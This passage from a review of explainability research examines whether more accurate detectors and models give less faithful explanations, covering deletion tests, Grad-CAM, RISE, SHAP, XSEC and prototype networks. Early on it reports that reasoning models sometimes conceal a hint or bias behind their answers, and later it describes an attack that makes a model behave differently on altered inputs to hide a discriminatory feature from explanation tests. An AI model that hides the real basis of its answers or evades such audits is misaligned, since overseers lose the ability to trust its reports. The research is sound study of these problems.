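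*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found the same problem in a related measure, which removes one step of the reasoning at a time and tracks how much the probability of the answer changes. The paper used a benchmark of reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human annotators had judged the reasoning unfaithful for 233 of 514 wrong answers (45%) but only 107 of 789 right ones (14%).

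The step-removal measure, which the benchmark provides for the two open models, often disagreed with those judgments. Faithful reasoning should score higher than unfaithful reasoning, but it did so only 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Correct answers with faithful reasoning had the lowest average score, 0.23, while correct answers with unfaithful reasoning averaged 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues think this happens because a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is removed. If so, the measure is biased against the models and answers that are most often correct.

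Human annotators can't see inside a model, so they may judge its reasoning unfaithful because it contains a visible error, even if the model did reason that way. Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer usually contains such an error, so the gap between 45% and 14% may be larger than the real difference.

Newer models write much longer reasoning, and some are specially trained to do so. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that these "thinking" models were generally more faithful than others, though they still sometimes justified an answer without revealing the bias behind it. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave reasoning models hints and found that faithfulness varied substantially between model families and with the text the researchers examined. A simple keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about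 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. An analyst who sees only the final answer could therefore miss a reason the model had written in its reasoning.

### Which comparison answers which question?

Someone choosing between two detectors needs a comparison across models. Such comparisons are the hardest kind to interpret because models differ in much more than accuracy, as Wizard and the Llamas did in the phishing study.

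Comparing several sizes of one model keeps most of the training method constant, so it can show whether a larger version is likely to give less faithful explanations. But size is only a proxy for accuracy, and larger models may also be more confident or more verbose, both of which affect faithfulness tests.

Comparing the explanations for a model's right and wrong answers helps show whether unfaithful explanations tend to accompany mistakes, because the model stays the same. It doesn't show which of two models gives more faithful explanations. The items a model gets wrong are also usually harder, so difficulty may account for some of the difference in faithfulness.

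Explaining correct answers more faithfully than incorrect ones does not guarantee that a more accurate model will be more faithful overall. In one experiment on news articles, Mistral 7B and the largest Gemma both explained their correct answers more faithfully. Gemma was more accurate, at 88.9% against Mistral's 80.6%, but its explanations were less faithful overall, averaging about 74% compared with 86% for Mistral.

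| Study | What the comparison varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | Six hate-speech classifiers | More accurate models better on comprehensiveness, worse on sufficiency |
| Pereira and colleagues | Three model types on 32 datasets | No consistent direction |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six models of different types and sizes | Larger models more stable; accuracy and faithfulness not measured |
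| Parcalabescu and Frank | 11 language models | More accurate models slightly more self-consistent, possibly by chance |
| Siegel and colleagues | 75 language models | More accurate models more faithful |
| Bhan and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | Right answers more faithfully explained in nine of 12 comparisons |
| Lanham and colleagues | Sizes of one model family | Less faithful above 13 billion parameters |
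| Bentham and colleagues | Sizes of three model families | More accurate models less faithful, on a measure the researchers distrust |
| Angdembay and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | Right answers more faithfully explained, according to human judges |

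## What makes accuracy and measured faithfulness come apart?

The clearest case of accurate models with unfaithful explanations comes from chip manufacturing, not security. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) compared four image classifiers and found that the better a network classified, the worse its explanations did in a deletion test. Most of this pattern disappeared when a different explanation method or test was used on the same networks.

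### Four networks that inspect wafers

A wafer map is a small image that marks which chips on a silicon wafer failed. Jia and colleagues used 172,950 maps that people had sorted into a "none" class and eight defect patterns, such as a scratch or a ring around the edge. About 85% of the maps were "none", so the researchers measured performance by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the nine classes and gives rare defects as much weight as common ones.

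DenseNet121 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are transformers, which split the image into patches and use attention weights to control how much each patch draws on the others. The researchers trained each network three times from different random starting points and explained 594 of its predictions with a method suited to its design.

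| Network | Macro-F1 | Explanation method | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Area under the insertion curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.853 | Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.511 |
| ResNet18 | 0.849 | Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.792 | Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.747 | Attention Rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 |

Ranking the models by macro-F1 gives the exact reverse of their ranking on the deletion test, although DenseNet and ResNet are too close in accuracy to rank reliably. ViT's explanations are also the most faithful on the insertion test, but Swin's are the least faithful.

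A weaker classifier may be easier to explain because it relies on fewer pixels. Jia and colleagues checked this by repeating the deletion test on 140 wafers that all four networks had classified correctly. The order stayed the same, with areas from 0.216 for ViT to 0.554 for DenseNet. Misclassified wafers therefore don't explain the order, but ViT could still have a simpler decision rule on the wafers it got right. Testing two explanation methods on the same network is more conclusive because the decision rule is the same for both.

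### The same networks with other explanations

Grad-CAM works on the last set of feature maps in a network, which are coarse grids that record where the network found various patterns. It weights each map by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the maps up and keeps only the positive values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

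$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is its number of cells and $y$ is the score for the chosen class. Stretching $L$ to the size of the image gives a heatmap. Swin's last grid is only $2 \times 2$ cells for these images, so Grad-CAM can do little more than pick out a quarter of the wafer. On ResNet, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same patch in the upper left whatever the defect was.

Attention Rollout follows the attention weights instead. ViT collects information from 256 patches in one extra token, which the final classifier reads. For each layer $\ell$, Rollout averages the attention weights into a matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to account for information that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

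$$R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + I\bigr)\,R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

After the last layer, the row for the extra token shows how much each patch contributed to it.

When Jia and colleagues explained ViT with Grad-CAM instead of Rollout, the deletion area rose from 0.221 to 0.492 (figures from one of the three training runs). Removing pixels in random order gave 0.480, so the Grad-CAM explanation was no better than chance. ViT's accuracy was the same in both tests, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Grad-CAM was also close to chance on the other three networks.

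The researchers then explained all four networks with RISE, which needs no access to a model's internals. RISE hides random parts of the image, records the probability of the chosen class each time, and averages the masks with those probabilities as weights:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i$$

The mask $M_i$ has values near 1 where the image stays visible and near 0 where it is hidden, $x \odot M_i$ is the masked image, and $f$ is the probability of the class. A pixel gets a high value if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. The study used 4,000 masks per image.

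The table compares deletion areas from one training run of each network. In the last column, the test replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the image instead of zeros.

| Network | Original method, zeros | RISE, zeros | Original method, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

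With RISE, the gap between the best and worst network shrank from 0.323 to 0.039. DenseNet still came last, but ResNet, which is almost as accurate, came first. RISE has an advantage in this test because it hides pixels by setting them to zero, exactly as the test does. That helps to explain its low areas, but the advantage applied to all four networks. None of the networks was inherently hard to explain by this standard.

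When pixels were blurred, the two more accurate networks scored higher on faithfulness than the two less accurate ones. A blurred cluster of failed chips can still look like a cluster, so marking exactly the right pixels does little to raise a heatmap's score. Jia and colleagues prefer replacing pixels with zeros because zero already represents the background in wafer maps, but they acknowledge that zeros in the middle of a wafer create images unlike the training data.

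The choice of explanation method therefore affected faithfulness itself. An inspector who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps would have learned almost nothing about which pixels influenced the network's output. Changing the filler affected only the measurement, since the networks and heatmaps stayed the same.

The pattern was different on a second dataset, MVTec AD, which contains 5,354 photographs of products and materials. The networks had to decide whether each item was defective. ViT was again the least accurate, but this time it also had the worst deletion area with its original method (0.770). ResNet had the best (0.413), followed by Swin (0.509) and then DenseNet (0.671), which was the most accurate network. RISE no longer gave the networks similar deletion areas. Its areas ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, and it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that had used Grad-CAM.

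Jia and colleagues treat this second experiment as exploratory because they trained each network only once and started from networks already trained on other photographs. They also tried only one design-specific explanation method per network in the main comparison. They conclude that a faithfulness score describes the combination of model, explanation method and way of altering the input, rather than any one of them alone.

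### Redundant cues

A detector can become more accurate by checking several signs of the same threat, and this alone can lower its faithfulness score in a deletion test. Suppose 80% of malware contacts a blocklisted server and 80% contains a known piece of malicious code. Suppose also that the two signs occur independently and never appear in harmless files.

A detector that checks only for the server has a recall of 80%. A detector that flags files with either sign misses only the files with neither, which are 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of malware, so its recall is 96%. But 64% of malware has both signs, which is two-thirds of what the second detector catches. In those files, deleting the top-ranked sign doesn't change the detector's verdict, because the other sign is still there.

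| Independent signs checked | Recall | Detections overturned by deleting the top sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 96% | 33% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 10% |

The average comprehensiveness of an explanation that names one sign would fall from 1 to 0.33 and then to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the explanation "this file contacts a blocklisted server, which is enough to flag it" would be true every time. The sufficiency test shows this, since keeping only the named sign always preserves the verdict. Good sufficiency combined with poor comprehensiveness therefore suggests redundancy. But in *HateXplain*, the more accurate hate-speech classifiers had better comprehensiveness and worse sufficiency, so redundancy probably wasn't the main cause there.

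Redundancy makes an explanation false if it claims that the file would have escaped detection without the sign. If it claims only that the sign was enough for detection, redundancy lowers its measured faithfulness but doesn't make it false. Some explanation methods also fail when signs are redundant. Occlusion hides one sign at a time, so the output doesn't change and both signs get zero. Shapley values give each sign half the credit. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) confirmed this weakness of one-at-a-time removal in forecasting models by planting redundant inputs whose roles they knew.

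Redundancy also lowers scores on CC-SHAP, the measure used in the phishing study. If a verdict depends equally on two cues and the explanation draws on only one, the score is 0.71 instead of 1. Wizard scored 0.12 on phishing emails. Redundancy would produce a score that low only if there were dozens of equally important cues, so a few redundant ones can't explain it.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a model's structure limits the scores any explanation can reach. It uses versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that average over every step of a deletion curve. One of its small models adds 0.7 if at least one feature of a first pair is present and 0.3 if at least one of a second pair is. Another adds the same amounts only if both features of the pair are present. The best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6 for the first model and 0.925 for the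 second. The best possible sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.325 for the first and 0.65 for the second.

Spreading the decision over more features also lowers measured faithfulness, even without redundancy. Edin and colleagues compared two linear models, using attributions known to be exactly correct for both. The model that depended mostly on one feature scored 0.90 on comprehensiveness, and the one that used all four features more evenly scored 0.75.

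Real language models differ just as widely in the highest comprehensiveness score they allow. On short restaurant and business reviews, the best possible ranking of the words averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly ideal for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading conferences that compared such scores between models without accounting for this difference.

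The correction takes an explanation's score, subtracts the lowest score any ranking of the features could get, and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. It often changed which models looked most faithful but rarely changed which explanation method looked best for a given model. Trying every ranking is impossible for long texts, so an approximate search estimates the highest and lowest scores. This took about a minute for a text of 100 words or word pieces.

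Some differences remained after the correction. On longer reviews, the best explanation method scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's way of combining words fits the assumptions of the explanation methods less well, which would be a real loss of faithfulness. A deletion curve alone can't distinguish such a loss from redundancy. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an explanation method for correlated features, notes the same limit in its own results. Correlated features left in the input may compensate for the deleted ones, but the curves don't show whether they did.

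### Effects that no list of numbers can express

One number per feature can't represent an effect that depends on other features. In the email detector, for example, the link was worth 10 points in some emails and 40 in others.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure how much a list of numbers gets wrong in such cases. They insert every possible subset of features into an empty input and compare the change in score with the sum of the subset's attributions:

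$$\text{total insertion error} = \sum_{S \subseteq D}\Bigl|\,v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr|$$

For the email detector, no choice of three numbers brings this total below 60 points. The Shapley values of 45, 25 and 5 reach that minimum by overstating the effects of the sender and the link when each appears alone. The occlusion values of 60, 40 and 5 give a total of 180.

You et al. proved lower bounds like this for networks built as sums of single-feature contributions, and the same arithmetic applies to attributions for an existing detector. In the functions they tested, the smallest possible error grew exponentially with the number of features. Part of that growth is automatic, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets in the sum.

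Their remedy is to give numbers to groups of features as well. Four numbers describe the email detector exactly: 30 for the sender, 10 for the link, 5 for the urgent wording and another 30 for the sender and link together. They proved that $m$ groups are always enough to describe a function that is a sum of $m$ products of features. For a complicated detector, though, $m$ may be far more than an analyst could read.

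Edin and colleagues show that two reasonable requirements for attributions can contradict each other. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present, and both are, then removing only one changes nothing. An attribution that predicts the effect of each removal must therefore give both features 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two values must also add up to 1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader impossibility result. It covers every method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for an input and its score for a baseline, and which treats features separately when the model does. Suppose a detector's only feature is the number of links, and it scores an email with no links at 10 and one with five links at 70. With the first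 email as the baseline, these methods must attribute 60 points to the links in the second, whether a sixth link would raise the score to 80 or lower it to 40.

The theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose an analyst uses the attribution to decide whether increasing a feature slightly would raise or lower the score. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models where the score falls, and specificity the lowest probability among models where it rises. Then

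$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the analyst can't be sure of doing better than chance. The proof starts with a model that has the desired behaviour near the item, then changes the model further away, where the baseline lies, to give the attribution any chosen value. The model type must be flexible enough for this, as neural networks usually are and linear models are not.

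A worst case is weak evidence about typical networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did better on images. The researchers recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and recording what the model does.

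Unlike redundancy, interactions between features make explanations that give one number per feature less faithful in themselves. They could also produce a real trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. If a detector becomes more accurate by learning that a link matters more when the sender is suspicious, a list with one number per feature describes it less well than it described the simpler version. But interactions cause this loss, and an inaccurate detector can have them too. An explanation can avoid the loss by mentioning the combination of link and sender.

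### Very confident detectors

Many detectors turn an internal score $z$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose curve flattens at both ends. Suppose a phishing link adds 4 to each of two detectors' internal scores.

| Detector | Internal score with link | Probability with link | Probability without link | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident | 3 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.684 |
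| Very confident | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The link adds 4 to $z$ in both detectors, but a deletion test that uses probabilities instead of $z$ gives the confident detector almost no credit for naming it. Higher confidence raises comprehensiveness up to a point, as in the earlier email example. The problem starts when the score is so high that removing the named features leaves it on the flat part of the curve.

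At that point the low score is a measurement problem, but gradient explanations themselves also fail where the output is flat, as the first section showed. The gradient of the probability is about 0.045 for the less confident detector and 0.00005 for the more confident one. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating Grad-CAM from the internal score, so flat probabilities don't explain why Grad-CAM failed on the wafers.

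Methods that only query the model can't avoid the problem so easily if they get only probabilities. RISE, for example, weights each mask by the probability the model outputs for the masked image. If the model is almost certain whatever the mask hides, all the masks get nearly the same weight and the heatmap mostly reflects chance.

That may have happened to DenseNet on the product photographs. With RISE, its deletion area was 0.938 and its insertion area 0.937, so the network was about as confident on average whether RISE's top-ranked pixels were removed first or added first. Removing Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels first gave a lower deletion area of 0.671, so RISE had missed pixels that mattered. Jia and colleagues suggest a different cause, that networks pretrained on other photographs represent images in very different ways. DenseNet may also classify a mostly black image as defective. Recording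 its score for the completely black image would help to separate these possibilities.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

If two signs of malware nearly always appear together, one detector may learn to use the first and another the second. Both then catch almost the same files, but their faithful explanations differ because each detector relies on a different sign.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can always meet three conditions at once: matching the model it explains, staying the same after retraining, and putting every pair of features in order. Retraining can produce two equally good models that each rely more on a different one of two correlated features. The ranking must then change between the models, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two features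 tied. The researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

Detectors often use gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and trains each one to correct the errors of those before it. When two features are correlated, whichever one the first tree uses gets most of the attribution, and the later trees gain little from using the other. In Caraker and colleagues' idealized model, the first feature's attribution is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the second's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, that factor is 5.3, even though the two features are equally informative. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

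They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This is a sensible way to learn which features carry information about malware in general, but the wrong way to show an analyst why the one detector in use flagged a file, because the average may not describe that detector. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, calls such an average a "ghost explanation" because it may not match any model that was trained.

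Bensmail repeatedly trained logistic regression models and random forests on medical and criminal-justice data and found that the SHAP values of equally accurate models fell into distinct clusters. In artificial data, the explanations split into several clusters even when the features were uncorrelated, but only if one training setting varied. When that setting stayed fixed, they formed a single cluster.

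However, the clusters may exaggerate the differences, because Bensmail subtracts the average explanation from each explanation and rescales the remainders to the same length. Two models with attributions of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are almost identical, but they become exact opposites after this step.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate variation caused by retraining from variation caused by SHAP's random sampling, which Warnecke and colleagues had also found. In one example, a model confidently rejected a loan applicant, and two SHAP runs on that model, differing only in the explanation method's settings, had none of their top three features in common. If sampling causes two explanations to disagree, at least one of the estimates is inaccurate, whereas both may be entirely faithful if the disagreement comes from retraining.

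Differences between equally accurate models therefore don't lower faithfulness, but they make comparisons less certain. If one training run can produce a model that is easier to explain than the next run's, a comparison needs several runs of each model. In Jia and colleagues' wafer experiment, the difference between ViT and the other networks held across runs. ViT's deletion area was between 0.188 and 0.223 in its three runs, while the other networks' areas were all between 0.413 and 0.544.

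The attack described earlier, in which a model behaves differently on altered inputs, which hides how it works, can also give a false explanation a high score in a deletion test. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, therefore propose a test called AXE that uses only real inputs. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the items most similar in those features, and checks whether the model's verdicts on them predict its verdict on the item being explained. AXE detected every attempt to use this attack to hide a discriminatory feature.

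But AXE measures whether the named features predict the detector's verdict, not whether the detector used them. Because the two malware signs nearly always appear together, an explanation that named the wrong one would score about as well as one that named the right one. A deletion test would distinguish the two explanations, provided that the detector behaves sensibly on a file with only one of the signs.

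## Must a detector give up accuracy to be interpretable?

In tests on security data, interpretable detectors usually lose only a little accuracy, and sometimes none. But a small loss can double the number of false alarms, and interpretable detectors have lost more accuracy on phishing than on most other threats. XSEC, a recent detector, provides evidence on this trade-off and on the separate question of whether more accurate detectors get less faithful explanations.

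### A debate that began in statistics

The statistician Leo Breiman described the trade-off in a 2001 essay, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. He advised aiming for accuracy first and working out afterwards why the model predicts well, which is roughly what post-hoc explanation methods are meant to do.

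DARPA, the US defence research agency, built its explainable AI programme around the same idea. A chart in the programme's 2016 call for proposals showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable technique and decision trees as the reverse. The programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their accuracy.

Rudin attacked that chart in the 2019 paper against black boxes discussed earlier. The chart was not based on data, and Rudin asked whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. Rudin argued that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well when the features are meaningful, such as a person's age or number of past offences. In one of the paper's examples, three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with far more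 inputs. Rudin added that people can spot and fix errors in a readable model, so the finished system may even be more accurate.

Rudin's more general argument starts from an observation in Breiman's essay. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 possible inputs, and many of the resulting regression models fit the data almost equally well. Rudin reasons that if a great many different models come close to the best accuracy on a dataset, at least one of them is likely to be readable. That model isn't guaranteed to exist, however, and it may be hard to find if it does. The argument is also less convincing for images or raw text, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself.

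The trade-off has to exist in one narrow sense, because readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. It may be equally accurate, though, and when training data is limited, a simpler model can be more accurate in practice because it is less likely to fit noise. The size of the gap is what matters, and it depends on what counts as readable.

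Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, describe the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious, partly because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. They asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each feature in two tabular datasets, one about telecoms customers who might leave and one about the physical measurements of smokers and non-smokers. They then kept the five best-understood of the ten most predictive features, and compared models built on those five with models built on the five most predictive. Classification performance stayed high. The method makes the features in an explanation easier to understand, but doesn't make the explanation more faithful.

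### Explainable boosting on phishing data

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is one of the stronger readable models for tabular data. It adds up separate contributions from single features and from some pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting value, each $f_i$ is a curve that gives feature $i$'s contribution at each of its values, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. Training builds these functions from many small decision trees, each limited to one feature or one pair. People can plot every curve, so the model needs no post-hoc explanation.

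The email detector from the first section has this form, with one pair term for the sender and link together, so an EBM could reproduce it exactly and list its points as the explanation. An EBM still couldn't represent effects that involve three or more features at once.

*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box and White-Box Machine Learning Model in Phishing Detection* (Fajar, Yazid and Budi, 2024) tested an EBM against XGBoost, whose trees can combine many features, on 12 public phishing datasets. XGBoost was more accurate on eight, the EBM was more accurate on two, and they tied on two. On average, XGBoost was 0.9 percentage points more accurate. The table shows the EBM's three largest losses, then its best result.

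| Items in the dataset | Accuracy, XGBoost | Accuracy, EBM | False positive rate, XGBoost | False positive rate, EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 662,591 | 82.6% | 79.7% | 20.7% | 24.5% |
| 11,055 | 97.4% | 94.8% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| 247,950 | 91.0% | 89.2% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| 129,698 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

On the second dataset, a loss of 2.7 points in accuracy went with more than twice as many false alarms. The EBM also took much longer to run on large datasets: about three hours on the largest, compared with nine seconds for XGBoost. (One of the published figures must be a mistake. It gives the EBM a false positive rate of 7.4% on a dataset where its accuracy was 99.99%.)

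Fajar and colleagues conclude that the EBM is better suited to uses that require explanations, but their evidence is weak. They plotted SHAP values for both models and judged by eye how stable, accurate and useful the explanations looked. They counted an explanation as accurate if the most important features matched what experts would expect, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. SHAP is also an odd choice for an EBM, since the model's own curves already show each feature's exact contribution.

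### How XSEC builds explanations into a neural network

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a neural network detector that classifies an item by comparing parts of it with learned patterns called prototypes. The explanation comes from the same comparison.

1. **Masks.** Each prototype has a mask, a list of ones and zeros that selects a few features and sets the others to zero. XSEC learns the masks in training and then applies the same ones to every item.
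2. **Encoding.** A neural network called the encoder turns each masked copy of the item into a vector.
3. **Similarity.** XSEC measures how far each vector is from the corresponding prototype, which is a vector of the same length, and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. **Verdict.** A final layer combines the similarity scores into a probability for each class. It sees nothing else about the item.
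5. **Explanation.** XSEC takes the few best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity.

In symbols, the similarity score $s_j$ and the feature importances $w$ are

$$s_j = \log\frac{\lVert f(x \odot m_j) - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert f(x \odot m_j) - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon} \qquad\qquad w = \sum_{j \in I} s_j\, m_j$$

where $x$ is the item, $m_j$ is the mask for prototype $p_j$, $f$ is the encoder, $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $I$ contains the best-matching prototypes.

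Suppose XSEC had three phishing prototypes for the example email, and $\epsilon$ were 0.0001:

| Features the mask selects | Squared distance from the prototype | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| sender, link | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| link, urgent wording | 1 | 0.69 |
| urgent wording | 4 | 0.22 |

If the explanation uses the best two, the link gets 2.40 + 0.69 = 3.09, the sender 2.40 and the urgent wording 0.69.

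Training penalizes wrong verdicts and items that lie far from every prototype of their own class. It also penalizes masks that select many features, contain values between 0 and 1, or resemble each other. These penalties need careful balancing. When Shreekumar and colleagues removed the penalty for similar masks, the phishing detector learned masks that selected nothing, so every feature had an importance of zero.

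XSEC is only partly readable. A person can see which features each mask selects and how well each prototype matches, but not how the encoder turns those features into a vector. The first mask gives the sender and the link equal credit even if the encoder hardly uses one of them. The explanation also leaves out the prototypes of the other classes and the weights in the final layer, both of which affect the verdict. Building an explanation into a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful, and XSEC's explanations need the same tests as any others.

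### What XSEC costs in accuracy

Shreekumar and colleagues tested XSEC on five tabular datasets with ten prototypes per class and compared it with four kinds of neural network. The table compares XSEC with the most accurate of these networks on each dataset.

| Task | XSEC accuracy | Best baseline accuracy | XSEC false positive rate | Baseline false positive rate | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
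| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.00% | convolutional network, tied with a plain network |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% | 7.10% | 3.10% | convolutional network |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.47% | 1.10% | 0.85% | ProtoPNet |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 96.56% | 1.32% | 0.88% | ProtoPNet |
| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 100.00% | 0.03% | 0.00% | ProtoPNet |

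The paper calls the loss of accuracy minimal, which is true on the two network tasks. The gap is largest on phishing, where XSEC wrongly flagged 71 of the roughly 1,000 legitimate websites in the test set and the convolutional network wrongly flagged 31. XSEC also caught slightly fewer phishing sites, at 94.8% against 96.0%.

ProtoPNet, the best baseline on three tasks, is a prototype model. Its designers built it to explain image classifications, and Shreekumar and colleagues adapted it to tabular data. So the most accurate network was often one designed for interpretability, though it lost much of its interpretability in the adaptation. The original compares parts of an image that people can look at, but the adapted version had to use gradients to identify which features mattered.

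The researchers measured faithfulness with the three tests introduced with LEMNA. XSEC did best on three of the five datasets in the synthetic test, which keeps the features named in the explanation and randomizes the others. In the augmentation test, which transplants the named features into an item of another class, XSEC came first only on network intrusion. Occlusion did best in the deduction test, as one might expect, since both work by removing features. XSEC consistently beat ProtoPNet's explanations, so on the three tasks where ProtoPNet was the best baseline, the more accurate model had the less faithful explanations. But the two models obtain their explanations in different ways, and the earlier wafer experiment showed that this can matter a lot.

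XSEC is also fast, explaining the phishing test set in 1.4 seconds, compared with 43 seconds for SHAP and almost nine minutes for LEMNA. It gives the same explanation every time for a given model and item, but so do integrated gradients and occlusion.

### More prototypes, more accuracy, less faithfulness

Varying the number of prototypes tests the faithfulness claim better than comparing XSEC with other networks, because the design and the explanation method stay the same. The table gives XSEC's accuracy for different numbers of prototypes per class.

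| Task | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 90.05% | 98.95% | 99.70% | 99.80% |
| Phishing websites | 56.75% | 93.85% | 95.30% | 95.15% |
| Network intrusion | 86.05% | 99.15% | 99.33% | 99.47% |
| Windows malware families | 23.08% | 94.79% | 95.13% | 95.23% |
| Types of network attack | 99.25% | 99.92% | 99.83% | 99.87% |

With 30 prototypes, XSEC matches the best baseline on network intrusion and comes close on PDF malware. On phishing, using 20 prototypes closes more than half of the gap and lowers the false positive rate from 7.1% to 5.6%.

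The explanations became less faithful, though. On phishing and Windows malware, faithfulness peaked at ten prototypes and then declined. The decline was slight on PDF malware and severe on the two network tasks. Adding prototypes up to ten improved both accuracy and faithfulness on phishing and Windows malware, so there was no trade-off in that range. There was also no trade-off on the network-attack task, because adding prototypes beyond ten reduced faithfulness without improving accuracy.

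Shreekumar and colleagues suggest that extra prototypes add noise to the explanation, especially when a dataset has few features to divide among them. The length of XSEC's explanations probably contributes too. Every explanation in this experiment used only the three best-matching prototypes, which leave more of a verdict unexplained when there are 30 prototypes than when there are ten. If that is the cause, a longer explanation might recover some of the lost faithfulness. The researchers found that three prototypes per explanation generally worked best, but they tested other numbers only on the detectors with ten prototypes per class.

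They also increased the number of input features on the Windows malware task from 100 to 200 and then 500. Accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.6% and 96.4%, but explanations were more faithful with fewer features. Extra features can be redundant, which lowers scores in deletion tests even when the explanation is true. The number of prototypes rose at the same time, from 10 to 20 and 50, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The researchers recommend reducing the number of features before training, which in this case would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points.

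### Training a detector to be easier to explain

Developers can retrain an accurate network so that existing methods explain it better, instead of replacing it with a more readable one. He, Lou and colleagues (2023) did this in *FINER* with three detectors: DAMD for Android malware, VulDeePecker for vulnerable source code, and DR-VGG for Windows malware.

FINER first uses gradients to find the parts of each flagged training item that matter most to the current detector. It then makes altered copies and continues training on them:

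- If the item really is malicious, one copy has the important parts replaced with material from harmless items. The detector learns to call this copy harmless.
- A second copy keeps the important parts and has the rest replaced. The detector learns to keep flagging it.
- If the item was a false alarm, the detector learns that both kinds of copy are harmless.

He et al. measured an explanation's faithfulness by replacing the parts it ranked highest (25 functions in a malicious program or 10 tokens of source code) and recording how far the detector's predicted probability of "malicious" or "vulnerable" fell.

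| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop before, integrated gradients | Drop after, integrated gradients | Drop before, LIME | Drop after, LIME |
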